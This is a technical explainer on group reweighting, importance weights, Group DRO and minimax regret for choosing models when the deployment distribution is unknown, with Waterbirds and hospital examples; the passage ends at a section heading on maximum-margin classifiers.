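# Group reweighting and validation-set tuning when the test distribution is unknown

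## Training data, groups and an unknown deployment distribution

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can predict the labels of new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, but often they do not, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner, a product reaches a country where nobody collected data, or one kind of customer becomes more common. The deployment distribution, also known as the test or target distribution, is the distribution of inputs and labels that the model meets in use. The people who build the model may have no way to describe this distribution at training time.

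Two remedies are widely used. Group reweighting changes how much particular groups of examples count in training. Validation-set tuning trains the model under many settings, such as different learning rates and training lengths, and keeps the version that scores best on held-out labelled data. Both depend on a guess about the deployment distribution, even when that guess is unstated.

### The Waterbirds dataset

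A small dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem. It consists of birds cut out of an existing photograph collection and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) or a landbird (all other birds). The training set places 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or lake background and 95% of the landbirds on a forest background. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between water and land backgrounds.

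| Group | Training images | Share of training | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 |

Two versions of these counts circulate. The table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, swaps both the bird labels and the background labels, so the 56 waterbirds on land appear as landbirds on water and the 3,498 landbirds on land appear as waterbirds on water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes with the same error, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the table. The correct version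 is the one that matches the original description by Sagawa and colleagues, who give 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The 95% rule can't be used to tell the versions apart because it holds under both. The table above follows LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, whose counts agree with the original description. Some of the bird labels in the dataset are also wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) traces these errors to similar species names, which put some landbirds among the waterbirds, and offers a corrected version, but LaBonte and colleagues used the original to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

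A group is a subset of the data defined by a label, an attribute or both. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. The bird is the intended feature, the one the designer wants the model to use. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but may not do so in deployment. A rule that labels an image "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is correct on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is correct on half of the validation images, where each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

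Ordinary training gives a model little reason to avoid such a rule. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and the loss $\ell$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way in 2019, it classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. On test images it reached 97.3% on average, with the groups counted in their training proportions, and 60.0% on the group where it did worst. That second figure is its worst-group accuracy, the usual yardstick in this literature. It varies a good deal with the training recipe: Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM on the same data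 after choosing its settings with a group-labelled validation set.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained the same network by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, all three networks scored about 94%. So all three had learned to recognise the birds, and the errors came from the background's influence on the final answer. The networks had been pretrained on a large general image collection, which probably helped.

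Waterbirds is artificial, and results on it do not carry over to every dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) set three criteria for a benchmark: ERM fails on some groups, methods get different scores, and the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do. Waterbirds meets all three, but the method that did best on it came second from last on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. By the measure that Bell and colleagues propose, the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but not of NICO++. Waterbirds is a good guide to problems where a spurious feature competes with the right one and the data contain at least a few examples that distinguish them.

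### Weights that turn one mixture into another

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples inside group $g$, and let $\alpha_g$ be the share of group $g$ in training. The training distribution is then a mixture,

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g(x,y).$$

If deployment contains the same groups in other proportions $\beta_g$, then

$$p_{\text{test}}(x,y)=\sum_g \beta_g P_g(x,y).$$

Each set of shares adds up to one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this notation in *Change is Hard* and assume the practitioner never observes $\beta$.

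Suppose for a moment that both distributions are known. Give each training example the weight $w(x,y)=p_{\text{test}}(x,y)/p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. For any fixed model $f$, the expected weighted loss on training data is

$$\sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y} p_{\text{test}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The training probabilities cancel, leaving the expected loss in deployment. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) This importance-weighting identity lets someone who has only training data estimate that loss without bias for a given model.

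The cancellation needs $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)>0$ wherever $p_{\text{test}}(x,y)>0$, which means training must cover everything that deployment contains. Where it does not, the left-hand sum has no term for the missing examples, and the weighted loss silently omits the model's errors on them. For example, the version of Waterbirds with a 100% match between bird and background contains no waterbirds on land, so there are none to reweight. Real collections have this problem too. In the version of NICO++ that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group has no training images.

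For groups the weight becomes very simple. Each example belongs to exactly one group, so for an example in group $g$ the numerator is $\beta_g P_g(x,y)$ and the denominator is $\alpha_g P_g(x,y)$. The factor $P_g$ drops out:

$$w_g=\frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g}.$$

The formula needs only two lists of group proportions, not a model of the image distribution, provided that the distribution of images within each group stays the same. The example below applies it to two candidate deployments of a Waterbirds classifier, one with the four groups in equal shares and one with the validation set's shares.

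| Group | Weight if all groups are equally common | Weight if deployment resembles the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Landbirds on water | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Waterbirds on land | 21.4 | 9.5 |

The weight on the 56 waterbirds on land differs by more than a factor of two between the two deployments, and a different group has the largest weight in each, although people would call both "balanced". With a weight of 21.4, one wrong label among those 56 images counts as much as 21 wrong labels would in plain ERM. The identity is exact in expectation, but any one estimate can be far off because only 56 images represent a quarter of the deployment distribution.

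Conversely, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, training with weights $w$ on a distribution $P$ is equivalent to ordinary training on another distribution $Q$, proportional to $wP$. Any set of positive weights is therefore correct for some deployment distribution. Plain ERM, which sets every weight to one, is correct when $\beta=\alpha$, so choosing not to reweight assumes a particular $\beta$ just as reweighting does.

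### Subpopulation, covariate and label shift

In subpopulation shift, the change just described, group proportions change while each group's own distribution stays fixed. A speech recogniser trained mostly on adults and then installed in schools faces this shift, as long as adults and children each sound the way they did in the training recordings. The groups may also be domains, meaning data sources or settings, such as one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, where the test domains never occur in training. The coverage condition usually fails in domain generalisation, and importance weights then cannot correct for the change.

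Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the input does not. For example, an estate agent might build a price model mainly on flats and then use it mainly on houses. This is covariate shift if a property with a given description still sells for the same price. The conditional label probabilities in the ratio cancel, leaving a weight that depends only on the input, $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the original source for this form.

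Under label shift, class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In a flu epidemic, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. The weight becomes $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$, a ratio of class frequencies, and label shift is subpopulation shift with the classes as groups.

Real datasets don't come labelled with the kind of shift they contain. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the move from the Waterbirds training images to its evaluation images as likely to involve both covariate and label shift. The change in label frequencies looks slight in the counts above, with waterbirds making up 23.2% of the training set and 22.2% of the validation set. Nearly all the change is in how often each background appears within each class, which label shift assumes stays fixed.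 Whether covariate shift fits depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole image, with the bird in plain view, covariate shift fits because a given image would have the same correct label in either set, apart from labelling errors. It does not fit if the input is only the background, since a land background goes with a landbird 98.4% of the time in training and 77.8% of the time in validation. This second case effectively applies to a model that relies on the background.

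### Four states of knowledge

A practitioner's options depend on how much of $p_{\text{test}}$ is known. The easiest case is when both the groups and their deployment shares $\beta$ are known, for example because a clinic has records of its patient mix. Training examples from group $g$ then get weight $\beta_g/\alpha_g$. For tuning, if group $g$ has share $v_g$ in the validation set, weighting its examples by $\beta_g/v_g$ turns validation accuracy into an estimate of deployment accuracy. The only remaining assumption is that the distribution within each group stays the same at deployment.

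The next position is to have a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, but inputs without labels do not reveal which kind of shift produced them. Take a made-up clinic where 20% of patients have flu, and where 80% of those with flu cough and 20% of the others do. Half of the coughing patients then have flu. In January the share of patients who cough rises from 32% to 50%. Under label shift, flu must have risen to 50% of patients, and 80% of the coughing patients now have it. Under covariate shift, half of the coughing patients still have flu, and the overall flu rate is about 28%. The January records of who coughs are consistent with both types of shift, so choosing weights requires an assumption about which one occurred, perhaps based on knowledge of the disease. Tuning requires the same assumption, because measuring accuracy takes labels, and an old labelled validation set can only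 be reweighted to resemble January if the type of shift is assumed.

Often a practitioner has no deployment inputs either and knows only which groups matter. A model's deployment accuracy is $\sum_g \beta_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is its accuracy on group $g$, so it cannot be calculated without $\beta$. Which of two models is more accurate can also depend on $\beta$. For example, a hypothetical model that looks at the bird might be right 90% of the time in every group. The background rule from earlier beats it only when fewer than 10% of deployment images show a bird against the "wrong" background. Such images make up 5% of the training set and 50% of the published validation set, so the background rule would score higher on a validation set with the training proportions, while the other model would score higher on the published one. More training data does not remove this dependence on $\beta$.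 A practitioner can choose a particular $\beta$, commonly equal shares, or try to do tolerably under every $\beta$. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims for the latter by training against the loss of the worst group.

A proxy validation set is labelled held-out data that a practitioner tunes on because labelled deployment data are not available. Its group proportions determine which model is selected. A validation set normally comes from a random split of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues instead balanced the Waterbirds validation set so that they could compare methods with stable settings, and they acknowledge that this is unusual. They could balance it because they made the images themselves.

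In the last case, the practitioner knows neither the relevant groups nor anything about deployment inputs. For example, they might receive the 4,795 pictures with bird labels and no hint that backgrounds matter. The deployment distribution might differ in background, season, camera, or the age of the birds, and each possibility divides the data into different groups with different weights. One response is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a set this general can make a model too pessimistic, because it is trained for worst cases that would never occur. Narrowing the set requires specifying which changes are plausible, and the bird labels alone don't provide that information. The available validation set is a random split with roughly the training proportions, so choosing the model that scores best on it assumes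 that deployment will look like training.

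## Choosing group weights without a known target

A practitioner who knows the groups but not their deployment shares $\beta$ still has to settle on one model. Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$, and $m$ for the number of groups. The loss in deployment is

$$R_\beta(f)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g R_g(f).$$

Lowering the loss on one group usually raises it on another, so the practitioner needs a rule for trading off losses between groups. No rule would be needed if one model had the lowest loss on every group, because that model would be best under every $\beta$.

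### Five rules and three models

The simplest rule keeps the training shares, $\beta=\alpha$, which gives plain ERM. Balancing treats all groups as equally common, $\beta_g=1/m$. A practitioner with some idea of the deployment can instead choose a probability distribution over possible values of $\beta$ (a prior) and minimise the loss averaged over it.

We can choose a model by worst-group loss or worst regret without forecasting $\beta$. Minimising the worst-group loss means choosing the model whose largest $R_g(f)$ is smallest. Regret is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss achieved by any available model on the same deployment. Minimising the worst regret means choosing the model whose largest regret across all possible $\beta$ is smallest.

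Using a prior is less of a separate rule than it looks. The loss is linear in $\beta$, so for any prior $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_g\beta_g R_g(f)\Big]=\sum_g \mathbb{E}_\pi[\beta_g]\,R_g(f),$$

and only the prior's mean affects the choice. Someone who is sure that a group will make up half of deployment should choose the same model as someone who thinks it equally likely to be absent or to be everything. Any prior that treats the groups alike has mean $1/m$ and leads back to balancing. The spread of the prior matters only to a practitioner who would accept a higher average loss in return for protection against a very bad deployment.

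A made-up example shows how the rules differ. The two groups are hospitals A and B, and A supplies 90% of the training data.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, half and half | Worst group | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 40% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25 points |
| Model 3 | 10% | 33% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 33% | 5 points |

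Model 1 is best under the training shares, model 2 has the lowest worst-group error, and model 3 has the lowest worst regret. A model's regret on a group is its error minus the lowest error on that group, which is 5% on A (model 1) and 30% on B (model 2). Model 3's regret is 5 points on A and 3 points on B, so its worst regret is 5 points. Model 3 is also best under balancing, but only narrowly. If model 1's error on B were 37% instead of 40%, model 1 would be best under balancing, but model 3 would still have the lowest worst regret.

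If $b$ is the share of deployment data that comes from B, the average error rates of models 1, 2 and 3 in percentage points are $5+35b$, $30$ and $10+23b$. Model 1 has the lowest average error until $b$ reaches $5/12$, or about 42%. Model 3 is best from there to $20/23$, or about 87%. Model 2, which would be chosen for its worst-group error, is best only above that. At the training shares, its average error is 30%, compared with 8.5% for model 1.

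Some people would choose model 2 anyway because they think patients at hospital B should not face an error above 30%, however few of them there are. That is a judgement about what the hospitals owe their patients, so no information about $\beta$ would overturn it. But people who use worst-group loss because they lack a forecast are mistaken if they then assume the resulting model is the one most likely to do well.

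### The worst deployment consists of a single group

Guarding against every possible $\beta$ sounds like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but $m$ numbers are enough. The shares are non-negative and add up to one, so

$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)\;\le\;\sum_g\beta_g\max_{h}R_h(f)\;=\;\max_h R_h(f).$$

A deployment made up entirely of the group with the highest loss reaches this bound, so the worst-case loss over all $\beta$ is the loss on that group.

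The same holds for regret. Let $R_g^*$ be the lowest loss that any available model $f'$ achieves on group $g$. No model can beat all of these minima at once, so $\min_{f'}\sum_g\beta_g R_g(f')\ge\sum_g\beta_g R_g^*$, and therefore

$$R_\beta(f)-\min_{f'}R_\beta(f')\;\le\;\sum_g\beta_g\big(R_g(f)-R_g^*\big)\;\le\;\max_g\big(R_g(f)-R_g^*\big).$$

Regret again reaches its bound in a deployment with only one group. The lowest achievable loss is a minimum of linear functions of $\beta$, so it is concave. A model's regret is its own loss, which is linear in $\beta$, minus this concave function. Regret is therefore convex, and its maximum over all mixtures is at a corner, where only one group is present. Regret can be much smaller when the deployment mixes groups, and Model 3 has none when B's share is between 42% and 87%.

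These results also show how pessimistic the rules are. Few people expect a deployment with only one group, and someone who can put limits on the shares should use them. Suppose hospital B will supply at most half of the patients. Error is linear in the shares, so the worst case lies at one end of the allowed range. The worst errors for models 1, 2 and 3 are then 22.5%, 30% and 21.5%, which makes model 3 the best choice. If B supplies at most 30%, they become 15.5%, 30% and 16.9%, and model 1 is best. The uncertainty set, which is the set of deployment distributions that a method guards against, can therefore be small. Building such sets without group labels is harder, as discussed later.

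### The Group DRO update

Group DRO takes every mixture of the training groups as its uncertainty set. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as a contest between the model's parameters $\theta$ and a list of group shares $q$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

For a fixed model, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. Jumping there at every step would make training erratic, so their algorithm moves $q$ gradually. Each step goes as follows:

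1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, and then an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Compute the current model's loss $\ell$ on the example, and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the shares by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the new share: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell$.

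In practice people use small batches that contain several groups, so they can update several shares at once. Take two groups with shares 0.5 and 0.5, losses 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q=0.1$. The multiplications give $0.5e^{0.02}\approx0.510$ and $0.5e^{0.12}\approx0.564$. Dividing by their sum, 1.074, gives shares of 0.475 and 0.525. One step shifts the weight only slightly, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's share would reach 0.88 after twenty steps. Normally the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the shares move more slowly as the gap between the losses closes.

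An earlier algorithm for the same objective selected the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that, for convex losses, the gradual version approaches the best achievable worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound contains a factor of $m$, the number of groups, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows at least with the square of $m$. The bound does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm behaved well on them and added less than 5% to the running time. Networks need unusually strong regularisation before Group DRO improves on ERM, for reasons the next section discusses.

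The final shares cannot always be used as ordinary fixed weights to recover the Group DRO solution. For convex losses and a convex set of models, Sagawa and colleagues show that some fixed distribution in the uncertainty set has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers, but finding that distribution requires solving the worst-case problem first. Without convexity, such a distribution may not exist. Suppose there are only three models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but under any fixed weights one of the other two has an average loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting selects the third.

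In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO, whose weights change during training, with simple balancing, which samples every group equally often. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, in which gender is a spurious feature for hair colour. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Balancing came close to Group DRO on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it did worse than plain ERM, both on average and on the worst group. The smallest MultiNLI group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so balancing gave each example in that group a weight of about 23. The researchers thought this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

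### Regret and noisy groups

A high loss on a group can mean that the model fits it poorly or that no model could do better. Worst-group loss does not distinguish between these cases. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. The task is to estimate the mean of a number with a single guess, scored by squared error. The number may come from either of two sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5. The available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

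| Guess | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss gives a guess of 0.6, which is poor for the constant source and only slightly better than 0.3 for the random one. The loss on the random source includes 0.25 of noise that no guess can remove. Minimax regret removes this noise from the comparison by subtracting the lowest achievable loss on each source, and it gives a guess of 0.3.

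The same problem arises in the hospital example if the scans at B are so blurred that every available model errs on at least 30% of them. Moving from model 3 to model 2 then raises accuracy by 3 points at B and lowers it by 20 points at A. Training with Group DRO has this problem too. B's loss stays above A's however well the model does on B, so B's share of the weight keeps rising until A's loss rises to match B's or A has almost no weight left. The main objection to worst-case rules is that they can make a model much worse for the other groups while barely improving it for the noisiest one. Agarwal and Zhang conclude that the worst-loss objective is reasonable when the candidate distributions have similar noise levels.

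They propose minimising the worst regret directly. Like Group DRO, their algorithm alternates between fitting a model to the current weights and raising the weight of the distributions where that model does badly, but it measures performance by regret. It needs the lowest achievable loss on every candidate distribution, which means training a reference model for each. By the result above, $m$ reference models are enough for all mixtures of $m$ groups. An older form of the idea, for unknown class proportions, is the minimax regret classifier that Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro published in 2007, cited in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023).

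Regret also has weaknesses, and Agarwal and Zhang give an example where minimizing worst-case loss arguably leads to a better choice. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimax regret selects the second model, while worst-case loss selects the third, whose loss is only slightly higher on the first distribution and 0.5 lower on the second. Minimax regret does this because the first model, though useless on the second distribution, has zero loss on the first, so regret there is measured against zero.

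Adding a model that nobody would use can also change the choice between the others. If the hospital example includes a fourth model, with errors of 90% on A and 5% on B, the lowest error on B falls from 30% to 5%, and the worst regrets of models 1, 2 and 3 become 35, 25 and 28 points. Minimax regret now selects model 2 instead of model 3, although neither model's error rates have changed. The list of available models should therefore be chosen as carefully as the list of groups. A reference model that only appears to reach 5% because it has overfitted a small group would distort the choice in the same way.

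For groups like those in Waterbirds, the worst regret over mixtures is just the worst-group loss. Each group has a single label, so a model that always predicts that label (for example, "waterbird" for the group "waterbirds on land") has zero loss on the group, and all the $R_g^*$ are zero. Minimax regret can help with noise only when the groups contain several labels, as hospitals or cameras do. Even then, it may not help if the reference losses are measured on training data, because a large network can fit each group perfectly, which again makes the training regret equal to the training loss.

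Subtracting the lowest achievable loss also treats that loss as unavoidable. If the scans at B are blurred because of an old machine that the developers could replace, a small regret hides a fixable problem that worst-group error would have revealed. Regret is suitable for choosing among existing models, but raw group errors are more useful for deciding where to spend money on better data.

### What unequal weights cost in data

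Agarwal and Zhang also give a bound for minimax regret with $n$ training examples. With high probability, the learned model's regret exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case regret by at most a term that scales mainly as $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n}$, where $w$ is the importance weight and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ takes its largest value over the candidate distributions. Very unequal weights make $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ large, which loosens the bound as a smaller training set would.

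The effective sample size expresses this shrinkage as a number of examples. Suppose the loss of a fixed model has the same variance $\sigma^2$ within every group. Its average over the $n_g$ examples of group $g$ then has variance $\sigma^2/n_g$, and the weighted estimate of the deployment loss has variance $\sigma^2\sum_g\beta_g^2/n_g$. An ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

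$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_g \beta_g^2/n_g},$$

which is also $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. With four equally common groups this is $16/\sum_g(1/n_g)$. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds the results are as follows.

| Assumed deployment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Same shares as training | 4,795 |
| Same shares as the published validation set | 913 |
| All four groups equally common | 652 |
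| Only waterbirds on land | 56 |

Balancing thus leaves the equivalent of about 14% of the data. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 73% of the variance under balancing, so collecting more images of that group would help most. Another 56 would raise the effective sample size from 652 to 1,026, while another 3,498 landbirds on land would raise it only to 656. Balancing more crudely, by discarding images until every group has 56, leaves 224. These figures describe how precisely one can estimate a given model's loss from the data. They are only a rough guide to how well a network trains on weighted data, but they show why weights that are correct in expectation can still be a bad choice.

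*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) makes that argument precise. The ratio $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ removes bias from the weighted loss but does not account for how much the fitted model varies between training samples. With limited data, weights closer to one can give a lower loss even on the deployment the ratio was meant to match.

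They work this out for linear regression with $d$ features and two groups. The groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Group 1 has share $\alpha_1$ in training and $\beta_1$ in deployment, and the analyst weights the data as if its share were $p$. For large $n$, the expected squared error in deployment is approximately $\sigma^2$ plus

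$$\big[\beta_1(1-p)^2+(1-\beta_1)p^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2\;+\;\sigma^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}\left[\frac{p^2}{\alpha_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-\alpha_1}\right].$$

The first part measures bias and is smallest at $p=\beta_1$. The second measures variance and is smallest at $p=\alpha_1$, where all the weights equal one. It is also $\sigma^2(d+1)/n_{\text{eff}}$, with $p$ in place of the deployment share. The best compromise lies between the two:

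$$p^*=\frac{\beta_1+\eta\,\alpha_1}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)}.$$

More noise, more features, fewer examples or a rarer group all move the best weights closer to plain ERM. A larger difference between the groups moves them closer to $\beta_1/\alpha_1$. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the training data and half of the deployment data, the standard weight $\beta_1/\alpha_1$ on each of its examples is 5. With 50 features, unit noise variance and group intercepts one unit apart, the best weight is about 3.6 for 1,000 training examples and about 4.8 for 10,000.

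No such formula exists for a neural network, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights. They set aside part of the training data, fit the model on the rest with the current group weights, and measure its loss on the held-out part, weighted by the standard ratio. They then compute how that loss would change with each group weight, adjust the weights and fit again. To limit computation, they retrain only the last layer of a network already trained on the data. They tested the search on Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI, with five runs each and a test set in which all groups count equally. The table gives worst-group accuracies with the standard weights and then with the optimised ones.

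| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-weighted ERM | 82.6% → 85.4% | 85.7% → 87.0% | 72.1% → 76.1% |
| Subsampling the large groups | 81.9% → 85.5% | 87.6% → 83.3% | 73.1% → 74.2% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% → 88.5% | 85.3% → 89.7% | 75.7% → 76.4% |

Across these and two further methods, optimising the weights significantly improved the search's objective in 12 of 15 comparisons, at the 10% level. For group-weighted ERM and subsampling, that objective was the average over equally weighted groups, and the gains were small, at most 1.1 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy clearly fell for two methods, by 4.3 points for subsampling and by 3.7 for a method that infers the groups from a first model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was the search's objective only for the second of these. These tests favoured the standard weights, because Holstege and colleagues tuned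 the other settings for those weights and then reused the settings for the optimised ones.

As the theory suggests, the benefit of searching for weights depended on how scarce the data was. When Holstege and colleagues trained group-weighted ERM on fractions of CelebA, the benefit peaked at about 10% of the data. It shrank again at 5%, probably because the held-out part had become too small to choose weights reliably. The search still requires a choice of target. Holstege and colleagues assumed equal group shares or the worst group, and they list an unknown deployment distribution as future work.

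Sagawa and colleagues respond to small groups in what looks like the opposite way. Their adjusted Group DRO minimises

$$\max_g\Big\{\hat R_g(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the training loss on group $g$ and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. The added term is largest for the smallest groups, so training puts more emphasis on them. The two approaches have different aims. For an average over known shares, noise from a small group harms the estimate of a model that serves everyone, and it pays to listen to that group less. For the worst group, the loss that counts is the one on new examples, and small groups usually have a larger gap between training and test. In the 2019 Waterbirds experiments with a strong penalty on large weights in the network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. The adjustment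 raised worst-group test accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and by 1.1 on CelebA. Setting $C$ too high made the large groups suffer instead.

### When the weights make no difference

All of this assumes that different weights lead to different models. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, point out that under covariate shift this depends on whether the model class can fit the true rule. The weights then depend only on the input, and the weighted loss is

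$$\int w(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x\big]\,dx.$$

If the class contains a model that minimises the inner expectation at every $x$, that model minimises the whole integral for any non-negative weights, so reweighting cannot improve on it. With finite data, reweighting can do harm because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

Weights matter when the model class is misspecified, meaning too limited to contain the true function. For example, the best straight-line fit to a cubic curve over a wide interval differs from the best fit over a narrow one. If deployment inputs fall in the narrow interval, giving more weight to the training points there improves the fit on those inputs. But misspecification alone does not make weights worthwhile. If the best line is close to the true curve everywhere, no shift in the inputs can increase the error much. A large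 error at a single point is also harmless unless deployment inputs concentrate there.

Almost every real model is misspecified to some degree, so Wen and colleagues ask only whether one model in the class is at least as good as every other under every weighting the practitioner considers plausible. If there is one, they show that the unweighted solution is such a model too, provided that the family of weightings is linear in its parameters and equal weights lie in its interior. The unweighted solution's loss minus the loss of the model that is best everywhere is linear in the weighting, never negative, and zero at equal weights. A linear function that reaches its minimum at an interior point must be constant, so the difference is zero for every weighting. The same reasoning applies to group shares, as long as every group occurs in training.

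A practical test is therefore to train one model without weights and another against the worst weighting in the family, then compare their worst-case losses on held-out data. A clear gap means that no single model is best for every weighting and that weights may help. In the three-model example, plain ERM selects a model with a worst-case error of 40% when another has 30%. Equal losses do not strictly prove that one model is best for every weighting, but Wen and colleagues consider the exceptions contrived and found none in their experiments.

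In 2014 they ran the test with linear models on eight classification datasets, a dataset of car fuel consumption, and survival records of 1,523 cancer patients. The gap was significant for a liver-disorder dataset and for the fuel-consumption data. When they replaced the linear models with more flexible Gaussian-kernel models, the gap was no longer significant on either. They then shifted the test inputs and reweighted the training data to match. Reweighting lowered the test loss of the linear models on the two datasets where the gap had been significant. Where the linear model already fitted well, reweighting brought no significant gain and in some cases increased the loss. A practitioner who finds a gap can therefore either reweight the data or change the model class, and changing the model class doesn't require knowing $\beta$.

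This argument assumes unlimited data, where only the true rule minimises the loss, and it may not hold for a finite training set such as Waterbirds. With the whole image as input, the shift in Waterbirds is close to covariate shift, and a large network can represent a rule that recognises the bird on any background. One model could then be best in all four groups, and the weights should not matter. Yet networks trained by plain ERM do much worse on some groups than on others. With only 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, many rules fit the training images perfectly, including rules that use the background and memorise the exceptions. All of these rules have almost zero loss under any weights, so which one the network learns depends on how training proceeds.

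## Making the weights affect a neural network

When a network can fit every training example, group weights could still affect which perfect fit it approaches during training. For linear classifiers, however, researchers have proved which perfect fit the classifier approaches, and that fit does not depend on the weights.

### The maximum-margin argument

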